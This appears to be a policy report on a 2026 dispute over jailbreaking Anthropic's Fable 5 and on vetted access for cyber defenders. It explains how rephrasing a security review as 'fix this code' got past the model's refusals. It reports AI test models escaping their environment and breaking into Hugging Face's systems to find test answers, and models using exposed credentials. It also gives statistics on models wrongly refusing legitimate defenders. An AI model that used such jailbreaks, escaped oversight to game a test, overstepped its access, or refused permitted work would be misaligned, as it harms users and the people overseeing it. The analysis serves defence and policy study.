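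At Anthropic's request, Katie Moussouris read a paper by Amazon's researchers and described it in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published by her company, Luta Security, which advises organisations on handling flaw reports. The researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws, and asked it to review the code for security issues. Fable 5 refused, but when they asked it to "fix this code", it did. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the patches.

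The model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the same request to look for weaknesses in somebody else's code. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘Fix this code’* that the Trump administration learned of the finding partly through a phone call between Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and the White House. It was unclear why Amazon had tested Fable 5 or when it first told Anthropic. An Amazon spokesperson said only that governments often ask for the company's advice on security risks and that the company does not share details of those discussions.

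The Commerce Department's order reached Anthropic on June 12, three days after the launch. It barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

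### The government's concern and Anthropic's reply

The administration cited national security. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the administration feared hostile actors could jailbreak the models. RANE (2026), a risk analysis service, adds that Amazon's report had reportedly raised concern in the White House about Chinese access.

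That concern was reasonable on its face. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, so a complete failure of the safeguards would have given the public nearly everything Anthropic had reserved for vetted partners. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 turned known crashes in Firefox into a full working exploit in 88.4% of attempts, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. An official who heard that researchers had got past the safeguards with three ordinary words might well have wondered what a foreign intelligence service could do. The government could also reverse a mistaken withdrawal within weeks, but not undo attacks that had already happened.

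However, the order did not match this danger well. An American criminal can type "fix this code" as easily as a foreign one. Mythos 5's vetted partners also lost access, although they did not need a jailbreak. These features make more sense if officials were worried mainly about China obtaining the model, rather than about this particular bypass.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the government's letter gave no details of the concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The company called the finding a narrow jailbreak that revealed a few minor, already known flaws, and argued that the same standard would stop every developer from releasing new models. Anthropic did not dispute that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted this done through a process set out in law, with clear rules and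 technical evidence.

On June 30, Anthropic acknowledged in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which the company's first statement had not mentioned. It also gave the same problem to eight other models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight Kimi K2.7. All eight, which the order had left available, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in the result, but if the result is right, the Amazon technique gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get from a free model.

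### The defenders' case

Moussouris went further than Anthropic and denied that the finding was a jailbreak. Security teams find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day, and she called help with that work the most valuable thing a model can do for defence. She argued that Anthropic could not remove the ability without making Fable 5 worse at repairing code. Moussouris co-wrote the international standards for flaw disclosure and created the Pentagon's first bug bounty. She believed she was the only outside expert who had read the paper, so other outsiders had little way to check her description.

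Part of the disagreement comes from how patches are tested. An engineer runs something that triggers the flaw in the old code but not in the new code. That test is also what security professionals call a "proof of concept", a demonstration that a flaw is exploitable. Moussouris could therefore call the scripts defensive while officials saw the beginnings of an attack, and neither would be wrong about what the scripts did.

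Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, said in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that the proofs of concept seemed to be what had alarmed the White House. He said that only the Mythos models could turn them into complete attacks without human help, and that nobody could give Fable 5 the whole Linux kernel and ask for all its security bugs.

Stamos also organised an open letter to the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. It had over 40 signatures by the evening of Sunday, June 14, and nearly 150 within days. The signatories included the chief executive of Sophos, the security chief of Zoom and a principal engineer at Google. They asked the government to lift the controls, arguing that:

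- the finding amounted to secure code review, which other models, including Kimi, could also do;
- Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the best American ones, so the order took a tool from defenders without taking much from attackers;
- future rules should rest on scientific evidence and a democratic process, and restrict models no more than public safety requires.

The letter shows that many experienced defenders thought the order was harmful. It is much weaker evidence about Amazon's finding, because most signatories had not read the paper. SC Media also quotes two critics of the letter. Davi Ottenheimer, who also opposed the order, complained that some signatories were playing down hacking abilities they had earlier presented as a threat. Zack Korman, co-founder of an AI security company, said the letter contradicted itself and that most defenders would not have access to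 Mythos anyway.

Korman has a point about the contradiction. If Kimi does the job as well as Fable 5, defenders lose little without Fable 5, and if Fable 5 does it much better, attackers would benefit too. The signatories could answer that Fable 5 saves engineers a lot of time on everyday repairs but adds little to what attackers can do. That may be true, but Anthropic's tests covered only a handful of flaws, too few to establish it for the model as a whole.

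### Restoration and the cost of the fix

On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30, and customers around the world regained access the next day, 19 days after losing it.

In between, Anthropic had worked with the government to train a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique from Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Anthropic also says that researchers from CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's own specialists do not seem to have shared the alarm behind its order, though only Anthropic's summary of their view is public.

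The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Moussouris had predicted that any fix would weaken the model for defence, and she was at least partly right. Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests, so an engineer whose harmless request is flagged gets a weaker model. Opus 4.8 is also one of the eight models that could produce the same demonstration, so the block may hinder an attacker very little.

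An attacker may also be able to rephrase the request, for instance by asking for a safer version of the code. The 99% figure does not cover untested wordings. Anthropic accepts this to some extent, since it does not try to block all low-risk security work.

### Scoring a jailbreak

After the episode, Anthropic started drafting a common severity scale with Microsoft, Google, other partners and Amazon, whose report had started the dispute. In its draft, Anthropic proposes five levels of Cyber Jailbreak Severity, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The level depends on scores for four things:

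| Criterion | Question | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | It speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | How many kinds of attack does the same technique work for? | It works across many targets and tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much work turns the technique into a running attack? | It works on the first or second try, with little skill |
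| Discoverability | How easily could an attacker obtain the technique? | It is already public, or nearly so |

The scorer adds the four scores to get a provisional level. Reviewers may not lower this level, but they may raise it, for example if no fix is likely soon or if the jailbreak has already revealed a critical flaw in widely used software. If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known the technique is.

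Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used logging component. If someone had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and got it to find Log4Shell before any other tool could, the capability gain would have been large, because the attacker would have learned of a way into countless undefended systems. A jailbreak that gets a model to find the same flaw today provides no capability gain and is rated CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects it.

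If Anthropic's tests are right, the rule puts Amazon's finding at CJS-0, the lowest level, because other widely available models could do the same and the capability gain is therefore zero. A government that had agreed to the scale beforehand would have had to explain why it was withdrawing a product over a finding at that level, or show that the tests were wrong.

The scale has some odd effects, though. A jailbreak of Fable 5 is rated less serious whenever a rival releases a model that will do the same work without a jailbreak. This makes sense for judging how much one jailbreak adds to the danger, but every developer's findings could score low while the total danger grows. A technique can also score zero on discoverability while a trusted reporter keeps it secret, then get the maximum score once it is posted online. Publication does increase the danger, but a researcher who thinks the developer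 is ignoring her could raise her finding's score by posting it.

None of the four criteria measures how much a fix would disrupt honest users' work. Developers need to know this too, because a low-level jailbreak may not be worth fixing if the fix interrupts thousands of people's debugging. The score is also not very informative unless someone other than the developer can check it. Capability gain is the easiest criterion to dispute, since the result depends on which other models the scorer tests and how thoroughly.

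### The HackerOne programme

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne where security researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks. It also said it was setting up a team to watch the main submission channels around the clock, and would begin emergency measures as soon as it confirmed a jailbreak of the most severe kind. The programme gives outsiders a clear place to send a finding like Amazon's, but it does not cover every flaw, since Anthropic treats fraud, for instance, as outside the scope of its cyber classifiers.

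The closest thing to a result is Anthropic's statement in the system card for Fable 5.1, a later model, that it had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak. This is mildly reassuring, but there could still have been any number of jailbreaks at the levels below critical. To judge the programme, one would want to know how many reports researchers sent at each level, how many Anthropic rejected and how long the fixes took.

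### When a report can shut down a model

The order gave developers a reason to fear outside reports. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an average report prevents $1 million of harm to the developer, but one report in 200 leads to a shutdown costing $300 million. The expected shutdown cost of a report is then $1.5 million, so the developer would be better off without it. If only one in 1,000 leads to a shutdown, the expected cost falls to $300,000 and the developer should welcome reports.

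Developers can't stop everyone from testing a public product, as Amazon's researchers showed, but they can favour testers who sign secrecy agreements, or tell officials less. Ma (2026), in *‘It’s not a jailbreak’*, quotes Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, who warned that laboratories might keep more models to themselves and, given how Anthropic's openness had turned out, become less willing to discuss possible flaws with the government. In Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, security experts warned that developers who feared being punished for abilities that defenders rely on might remove them.

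Amazon sells access to Claude through its cloud business, but it also competes with Anthropic by developing its own models. There is no evidence that it reported the flaw to hurt Anthropic, but a less scrupulous company could conclude that calling the White House may damage a rival more than reporting a flaw privately.

Kahn cites an Axios report in which an unnamed source said that Anthropic's decision to consult Moussouris may have helped bring on the order, because the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat". One anonymous source is thin evidence, but if the source is right, Anthropic made the outcome worse by asking an independent expert to check a finding, which is normally good practice.

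Anthropic itself responded by opening the HackerOne programme to testers and promising to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks. This may have been partly self-interest, since a developer that fears a surprise report to the White House has good reason to want to hear about flaws first. Anthropic was also less able to refuse than most companies, because it needed the government's approval to put its models back on sale.

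If reports could never threaten a release, developers would have less reason to act on them. AISI's work on Fable 5 shows that a finding may change little by itself. AISI's experts got the model to answer hacking questions and sometimes to carry out several steps of a malicious task, which sounds at least as serious as a request to fix some code. Anthropic described this in the system card and released the model while AISI was still testing. That may have been the right decision, because the jailbreak was unreliable on long tasks. But three days after the release, the government stopped the same model over a finding that Anthropic and the one outside expert who had read it considered routine.

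Tying the consequences to a flaw's severity would avoid both problems. For instance, a developer might get 90 days to fix a CJS-1 flaw, while a CJS-4 flaw might justify suspending the model at once. The open letter's signatories similarly called for transparent enforcement with "appropriate time given to remediate" (quoted in Defense One, 2026). An institute such as CAISI or AISI would need to confirm the severity score, because developers have a reason to understate their own flaws and rivals have a reason to exaggerate them.

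## Staged access for cyber defenders

In June 2026 a government order took Fable 5 away from engineers who were using it to repair code. A month later, people responding to a real break-in couldn't use the best hosted models because the models' safeguards blocked them.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) reports that an autonomous AI agent got into part of the company's production systems and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. The agent reached a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials. Hugging Face found no sign that the agent had tampered with the public models and datasets on its site.

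The responders wanted AI to use a log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. They first sent the material to frontier models through commercial APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked it because it was full of real attack commands. The team then used its own machines to run GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model that had refused none of SaferAI's tasks. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

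At that point Hugging Face did not know whose model had attacked it. It guessed that the attacker was either a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one, but both guesses were wrong. On July 21 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability with their refusals reduced and without the filters that customers face. The models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production database to find the answers to the test. OpenAI says its security team also noticed the unusual activity, but Hugging Face had already started containing the intrusion when the two companies made contact.

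OpenAI then brought Hugging Face into its vetted-access programme for defenders. In updates on July 28 and 29, OpenAI said it had deactivated the prototype and asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to assess how the models had behaved. It also reported a small number of cases in which its models had used exposed credentials on other services, including four accounts connected with this incident.

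The attacker had models with most of their safeguards removed, while the victim had models with all of them on. This is less typical than it sounds, because the attack came from a developer's own test and not from a criminal who had evaded the rules. The case shows that safeguards can stop a genuine responder during an urgent incident, but not how often that happens. Hugging Face does not name the models that refused, and it joined OpenAI's programme only afterwards, so nobody knows whether vetted access would have solved the problem at the time.

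Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own infrastructure before they need it. This is easier for a company whose business is hosting AI models than for a small hospital.

### How often models refuse defenders

In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the problem by analysing 2,390 conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every request therefore had a legitimate purpose, and any refusal was a mistake.

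| Conversations | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| With a security keyword such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| Without such a keyword | 11.2% |
| With a claim of authorisation, such as being on the defending team | 21.8% |
| Without such a claim | 11.6% |
| System hardening (closing off ways into a system) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
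| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The models refused requests with a security keyword 2.72 times as often as requests without one. But the overall refusal rate is so close to the rate without a keyword that only about 120 conversations can have contained one, which means nearly nine in ten refusals came in conversations with no keyword. The researchers trained programs to predict which requests the models would refuse. A program given only the keywords and claims of authorisation did little better than guessing, while one given a numerical summary of the whole request did well. The models seem to react to a request's general resemblance to an attack, so a defender can't prevent refusals just by avoiding a few words.

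The model refused requests more often when they claimed the work was authorised. When the researchers rewrote the requests to remove these claims, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. The highest rate in the study, 50%, was for requests with both a keyword and a claim of authorisation, but there were only an estimated ten or so of those. Such claims deserve some distrust because an attacker can type them just as easily. They would be more reliable if somebody checked them outside the conversation.

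The study's weaknesses include counting vague answers as refusals and using pattern matching to find them. Its three models also all date from 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o refused 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B refused 6.6%. The zero refusal rate for log analysis looks odd beside Hugging Face's experience, but the students were probably not pasting in thousands of live attack commands, and the hosted models of 2026 have stronger filters.

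No similar count for routine defensive work with 2026 models seems to be public. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across frontier models. In the same month, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gave figures from an internal test of advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits or getting around a login:

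| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, first vetted tier (Daybreak Blue) | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, second vetted tier (Daybreak Red) | 95.0% |

A low score on this test is partly what OpenAI wants, since criminals would like help with the same things. It does not mean that GPT-5.6 Sol refuses 98.5% of what defenders ask. Daybreak Blue removes the separate filters but leaves the refusals that OpenAI trained into the model. The small gap between the first two rows suggests that those trained refusals account for almost all the blocking on these requests, so a defender who needs this kind of help needs a different model.

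### From application to use

OpenAI calls its vetting system Trusted Access for Cyber and the wider programme Daybreak. Its process works roughly as follows, though Anthropic's differs in some details.

1. The defender applies. OpenAI may ask about an organisation's security work, what it wants the model for and which workspace it will use. It considers the risks and also how much the applicant could improve security for others. Buying more of its products does not guarantee approval.
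2. OpenAI checks who the applicant is. For individuals this includes a government ID, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Since September 1, 2026, individuals must also log in with a hardware-backed passkey, which makes a stolen password useless. Anyone who doesn't comply goes back to ordinary access.
3. The defender gets a tier that matches the work. Reading malware needs fewer permissions than writing a working exploit.
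4. The defender accepts limits on use. Under OpenAI's rules for its GPT-5.5 models, members could test only systems they owned or had explicit permission to test. They could not resell the access or build it into a product for customers.
5. The developer monitors what the defender does. This normally means keeping a record of it. An earlier version of Anthropic's rules required customers to have data retention switched on, and OpenAI's approval does not include an exemption from retention.
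6. Some requests still fail. The defender can then send OpenAI's support staff a description of the task and ask them to look at the block.

These checks give the model's developer outside evidence that a user is authorised, rather than just the user's typed claim. They also take time, so they suit planned work much better than emergencies, such as when a company discovers an intruder and can't wait days for approval.

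### Two companies' tiers

Anthropic at first offered access to fewer defenders than OpenAI did. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on April 7 that 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, would use the unreleased Claude Mythos Preview for defence. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. A week later, OpenAI offered a less restricted model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to thousands of verified defenders. The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* called the difference a philosophical split.

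Anthropic had kept the group small because it lacked good enough safeguards. When it expanded Glasswing in June, it said that, to its knowledge, no developer had built such safeguards yet.

The split has narrowed since then. In August, OpenAI divided Daybreak into Blue and Red. In October, Anthropic relaunched its Cyber Verification Program with three tiers and began moving Glasswing's members into the highest tier.

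| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers | Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access | Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red |
| Models | Recent Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models at every tier | Blue: general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol; Red: models trained for security work, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| What changes between tiers | How much the safeguards block | The filters, and at Red the model itself |
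| Individuals | Can apply for Defense Access | Can apply for either tier |
| Access through other companies' products | Defense and Red Team Access, on some platforms | Through approved security vendors |

Anthropic lists independent researchers, open-source maintainers and bug bounty hunters among the individuals who can apply for Defense Access. In April, they could use a Mythos model only if they belonged to one of about 50 organisations.

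A higher tier isn't always better for defence. In one of OpenAI's tests, in which a model has to find flaws and write them up, GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI thinks this is because GPT-5.6-Cyber's reports were sometimes shorter and less detailed. OpenAI recommends Blue as the starting point for most defenders.

### What Glasswing has found

The public doesn't see most results of staged access, because companies that use a restricted model on their own software usually patch the flaws quietly. Anthropic has shared some encouraging anecdotes, though it has a commercial interest in promoting its models. It reports that one release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. It also reports that a partner bank used Mythos Preview to help stop a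 fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

The public can follow the open-source part, because Anthropic scans such software itself and keeps a dashboard and a ledger of the results. Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for November 2:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
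| Reported to maintainers without that review | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Anthropic reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of 680 open-source projects, who had released patches for about 12% of the flaws.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports worse results. VulnCheck, which sells data about software flaws, counted only 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger. The same count, which Poireault (2026) covered in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, includes another 4,866 findings reported to maintainers but not marked as fixed. About 4% were therefore marked as fixed.

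Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the two sets of numbers and found that VulnCheck had copied them correctly. Of the 629, 217 have the status "fixed" in the ledger. The larger number also includes patches from maintainers who never answered the report. It is the better figure for judging whether software became safer, because those patches work too.

The choice between the ledger and the dashboard matters even more for the trend. VulnCheck complains that the ledger gained only 15 fixes between September and November. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) recorded 421 patches on the dashboard in September, so by that measure maintainers have added 208 since then. The same article counted roughly 2,300 reported findings, whether or not they were fixed. More than half of the 5,087 reports are therefore only weeks old, and it would be surprising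 if maintainers had dealt with them all. If all 629 patches were for the older reports, maintainers would have fixed about 27% of those.

VulnCheck also points to 1,654 findings that Anthropic had marked as duplicates, and takes this as a sign that other people found the flaws before Anthropic reported them. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as the same bug as another of its own findings. The number therefore shows that Anthropic recorded some bugs more than once, and is not evidence of rediscovery. Garrity had better evidence for that concern in September, when he found 18 flaws that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them.

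Only two of the 442 catalogued flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic are known to have been used in attacks. This could equally mean that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, as VulnCheck concludes, or that maintainers fixed flaws before attackers got to them, which was the purpose of the project.

Security writer Bruce Schneier complained earlier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic's refusal to release details amounted to "trust us". The dashboard has since addressed part of this complaint, because anyone can now check published findings against codes that Anthropic posted earlier. Schneier also denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. If he is right, keeping Mythos from the public protects less than Anthropic suggests, and giving it to partners helps them less too.

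OpenAI publishes less that outsiders can check than Anthropic does. It says GPT-5.6-Cyber found two flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code, which Google has at least partly patched. It also says the model found over 400 flaws in a popular operating system's core that could let an intruder gain greater control. OpenAI doesn't publish a ledger like Anthropic's, so outsiders can't tell how many of these flaws have led to patches.

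### What the reports look like to maintainers

Outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but they reviewed only 17% of the candidates. A finding counts as confirmed even if somebody had already reported it or the maintainer sees no reason to fix it.

Results were quite different for curl, a widely used program for moving data over the internet. In May its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, described five findings that Mythos had presented as confirmed. Hours of checking showed that three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a low-severity security flaw. According to VulnCheck, curl later received 34 reports through a newer Anthropic service, of which it rejected 19 as not security flaws, accepted six as low severity and had yet to judge nine. Cornelißen attributes this count to a LinkedIn post by Stenberg. The results may also not be representative of other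 projects, since curl is a single, carefully built program.

Claude also tends to overrate the severity of the flaws it finds. Among findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high, compared with 51.3% for maintainers. This makes it harder for a volunteer with little time to pick out the worst flaw, because about nine in ten are marked as urgent.

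Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) introduced OSS Scanner in October. Anthropic had found over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities in six months but had reviewed only about 6,000. Projects that join get free scans, and maintainers can ask for findings that nobody has checked. Maintainers who do so get reports sooner but take on the checking that Anthropic's contractors would otherwise do. This makes more sense for a well-staffed project than for one with a single volunteer.

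According to Anthropic's May report, quoted by longform.social, some maintainers had already asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. curl receives so many reports from all sources that since October 26 it has accepted those of low and medium severity only in public, where attackers can also read them.

Cornelißen runs a much smaller AI scanning service, which has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects. He says 80% now have fixes, and he credits his team's practice of checking each finding and supplying a working demonstration before a maintainer sees it. He has an interest in saying so, and 120 reports are easier to handle than 5,000. But the result suggests that maintainers will fix flaws quickly if the reports are few and good.

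### Why a head start may not be enough

Staged access is meant to give defenders a lead over attackers. A flaw becomes harmless only after someone has found, checked and reported it, written a patch, and persuaded people to install it. Whether this work finishes before attackers catch up depends on its slowest steps.

The earlier comparison of Mythos 5 with Kimi K3.1 Pro suggested a lead of about five months, or 150 days. Suppose finding a flaw takes five days, waiting for a reviewer takes 60, writing the patch takes 60, and the average owner installs it 40 days later. The total is 165 days, so the average owner is still exposed when attackers catch up. A model that finds flaws twice as fast would save only two and a half days, which is still too slow. Doubling the number of reviewers would save 30 days and cut the total to 135, if the maintainers could keep up.

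These numbers are made up, but Anthropic also says that human review limits how fast it can report flaws, and that it has confirmed many it has not yet passed on. If reviewers continue at about 1,000 findings a month, they would need more than two years to get through the roughly 28,000 candidates that nobody has reviewed or sent directly to a maintainer. Claude models added nearly 12,000 candidates between September and November.

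Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, two days after Anthropic counted 629 patches for 5,087 reported flaws. Most of the reported flaws were therefore still open when the public got a model of broadly similar hacking ability. The two models performed about equally in a test on simulated networks, which did not involve searching source code, so the result does not show that attackers could now find the 4,458 unpatched flaws.

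Until people install a patch, it can help attackers, as the Firefox attacks built from public fixes showed. The dashboard counts a patch when the maintainer releases it, so its count doesn't show how many machines have it. The people who install patches also have plenty of other work. Ullrich (2026), in *Microsoft Patch Tuesday July 2026*, counted 622 flaws in that month's Microsoft updates, plus another 427 in the software the Edge browser is built on. Attackers were already using two of the 622.

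Having AI write the patches doesn't work well yet. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both with their vetted-access settings, six serious, complicated flaws to patch. The models seldom closed every known way in without breaking something else. They often fixed only some of the vulnerable code, or added a check that passed the tests but left the cause in place. They would presumably have done better on easier flaws. A partial patch is a particular nuisance here because it reveals the flaw without closing it.

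In the earlier illustrative calculation, if attackers would find 20% of flaws themselves and 10% of unfixed reports leak, honest discovery helps only when maintainers fix more than 29% of the flaws reported to them. Glasswing's share is only 12%, though it should rise as the newer reports age. If only 1% of unfixed reports leak, the threshold falls to 4%, so a programme with a long backlog can still do good if it keeps the backlog secret.

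### Who is left out

At first, almost everyone lacked access to the model, and Glasswing's terms also limited what partners could say about their findings. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic changed its policy in May under pressure from critics who argued that such limits could disadvantage smaller organisations. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, had written that no contract should stop a partner from warning others about an urgent risk. A small company that uses the same software as a large bank has an interest in knowing what the bank's scan found.

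Small open-source projects can now get access in several ways, including Defense Access and free scans. Some have already benefited a lot. For example, 13 of the public flaw records on Anthropic's dashboard concern wolfSSL, an encryption library. At its launch, Glasswing offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. The credits can pay for both finding and patching flaws, but these projects mostly lack people, and credits can't pay for a volunteer to take time off work to read the reports.

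Later funding partly addresses this. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces $35 million in credits for organisations that help maintainers, and lists patching first. OpenAI committed $1 billion over six months for subsidised access, training and technical support. Mboizi (2026), in *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands*, reports that defenders with few resources get priority. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* describes Patch the Planet, in which OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits work together to find and fix flaws in open-source software. That scheme is probably the best fit, since it supplies people who can write the patch.

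A hospital or town council with no security researcher can't make much use of Daybreak Red even if OpenAI grants it access. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) announced that security vendors would build the models into products and services such organisations already buy. This reaches far more people than individual applications would, but OpenAI vets the vendor and relies on the vendor to know its customers.

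Access also varies by country. When Glasswing added about 150 organisations in June, Business Today (2026) named 14 of the 15 countries they came from. Eight are in Europe, and the others are Australia, Canada, India, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea. None of the 14 is in Africa, Latin America or South-East Asia. A bank in Nairobi still benefits when somebody patches Linux, but the programme's members are unlikely to scan payment software that only East African banks use. Individuals in other countries can apply for the newer tiers if they can pass the identity checks.

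Access outside the United States also depends on the US government. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic has been working with government partners to widen access to Mythos, with a focus on critical infrastructure. The June export order showed that officials could quickly cut off every foreign user, including those Anthropic had already vetted.

Bitcoin developers fit the vetting model badly for a different reason. Some work under pseudonyms and would have to give up their anonymity to pass a government ID check, and the project has no company that could apply on everyone's behalf. The stakes are high because a serious flaw could let a thief take money that no bank can return. OSS Scanner might suit these developers better, since it sends findings to a project without requiring its developers to run a restricted model.

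### Open weights or vetting

Open-weight models avoid nearly all of these problems. Nobody has to apply, show identification or live in the right country. No government order can switch off a copy that a defender has already downloaded. Hugging Face also noted that running the model on its own machines kept the stolen credentials in the log private. With vetted access, the developer usually sees and keeps what customers send, because it can't monitor misuse otherwise, and this gives a responder good reason to hesitate before submitting a log full of live passwords.

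Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, concluded that defenders everywhere should have broad access to AI. That view is unsurprising because his company hosts open models, but the incident supports him on one point. The responders needed a competent model that would read an attack log without refusing, and it did not have to be the best at hacking.

The case for vetting users is that anything released to everyone also reaches attackers. A developer can close a vetted customer's account if monitoring shows an attack, but nobody can recall published weights. OpenAI's action plan accepts that advanced hacking ability is unlikely to stay concentrated, and argues for spreading it to trusted defenders first. That argument depends on defenders having enough time before attackers catch up. If attackers catch up in five months and maintainers need eight to fix their software, restricting access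 delays attackers without giving maintainers time to finish.

Open models like GLM-5.2 already exist, so a hosted model's refusal no longer prevents attackers with suitable hardware from using AI to analyze logs. The decision about staged access concerns each new model that can do something the open ones can't, such as building the Chrome attacks that Kimi K3 failed to build. Vetting users before giving them that ability places little burden on most defenders, since few of them write browser exploits.

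Developers could reasonably set access checks by task. Reading logs, explaining malware and hardening a system would need light checks or none, because open models already do these things well enough. Writing exploits for unpatched software would require an identity check for as long as closed models are clearly better at it than open ones. The filters would still make mistakes on logs that contain thousands of attack commands, so a company would be wise to get approved before an intrusion and to keep a local model in case the approval doesn't work.

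## How wider access can leak to attackers

Vetting defenders works only if people the developer hasn't approved can't get access to a restricted model, and some apparently got access to Claude Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that a small group from a private Discord channel did so on the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing.

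### The case for keeping access narrow

Each additional person with access could have their account stolen, take a bribe, or send notes to the wrong inbox. Each risk is small, but they add up. Suppose, for illustration, that each person has a 1 in 2,000 chance per year of leaking something, by accident or on purpose. With 50 people, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^50, or about 2.5%. With 2,000 people, it is about 63%.

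*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes David Lindner, security chief at Contrast Security, making much the same point about Mythos Preview: "It was bound to happen." Glasswing had few member organizations, but he thought thousands of people inside them probably had access.

The harm from leaks depends as much on what leaks as on how often it happens. A stolen login to the public product gives an attacker little that he couldn't buy. A helpful-only model spares him the work of finding a jailbreak, and a list of filter thresholds lets him stay just below them. Stolen weights are worst, because the developer has no control over the stolen copy.

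Outside evaluators may also be easier to steal from than a large developer, and some work for several developers at once. A thief who broke into one evaluator could find several companies' secrets. Charnock and colleagues add that such evaluators could accidentally carry know-how from one company to another.

The best argument for restricting access to helpful-only models, filter settings and weights is that attackers lack them and could get them through anyone who has access.

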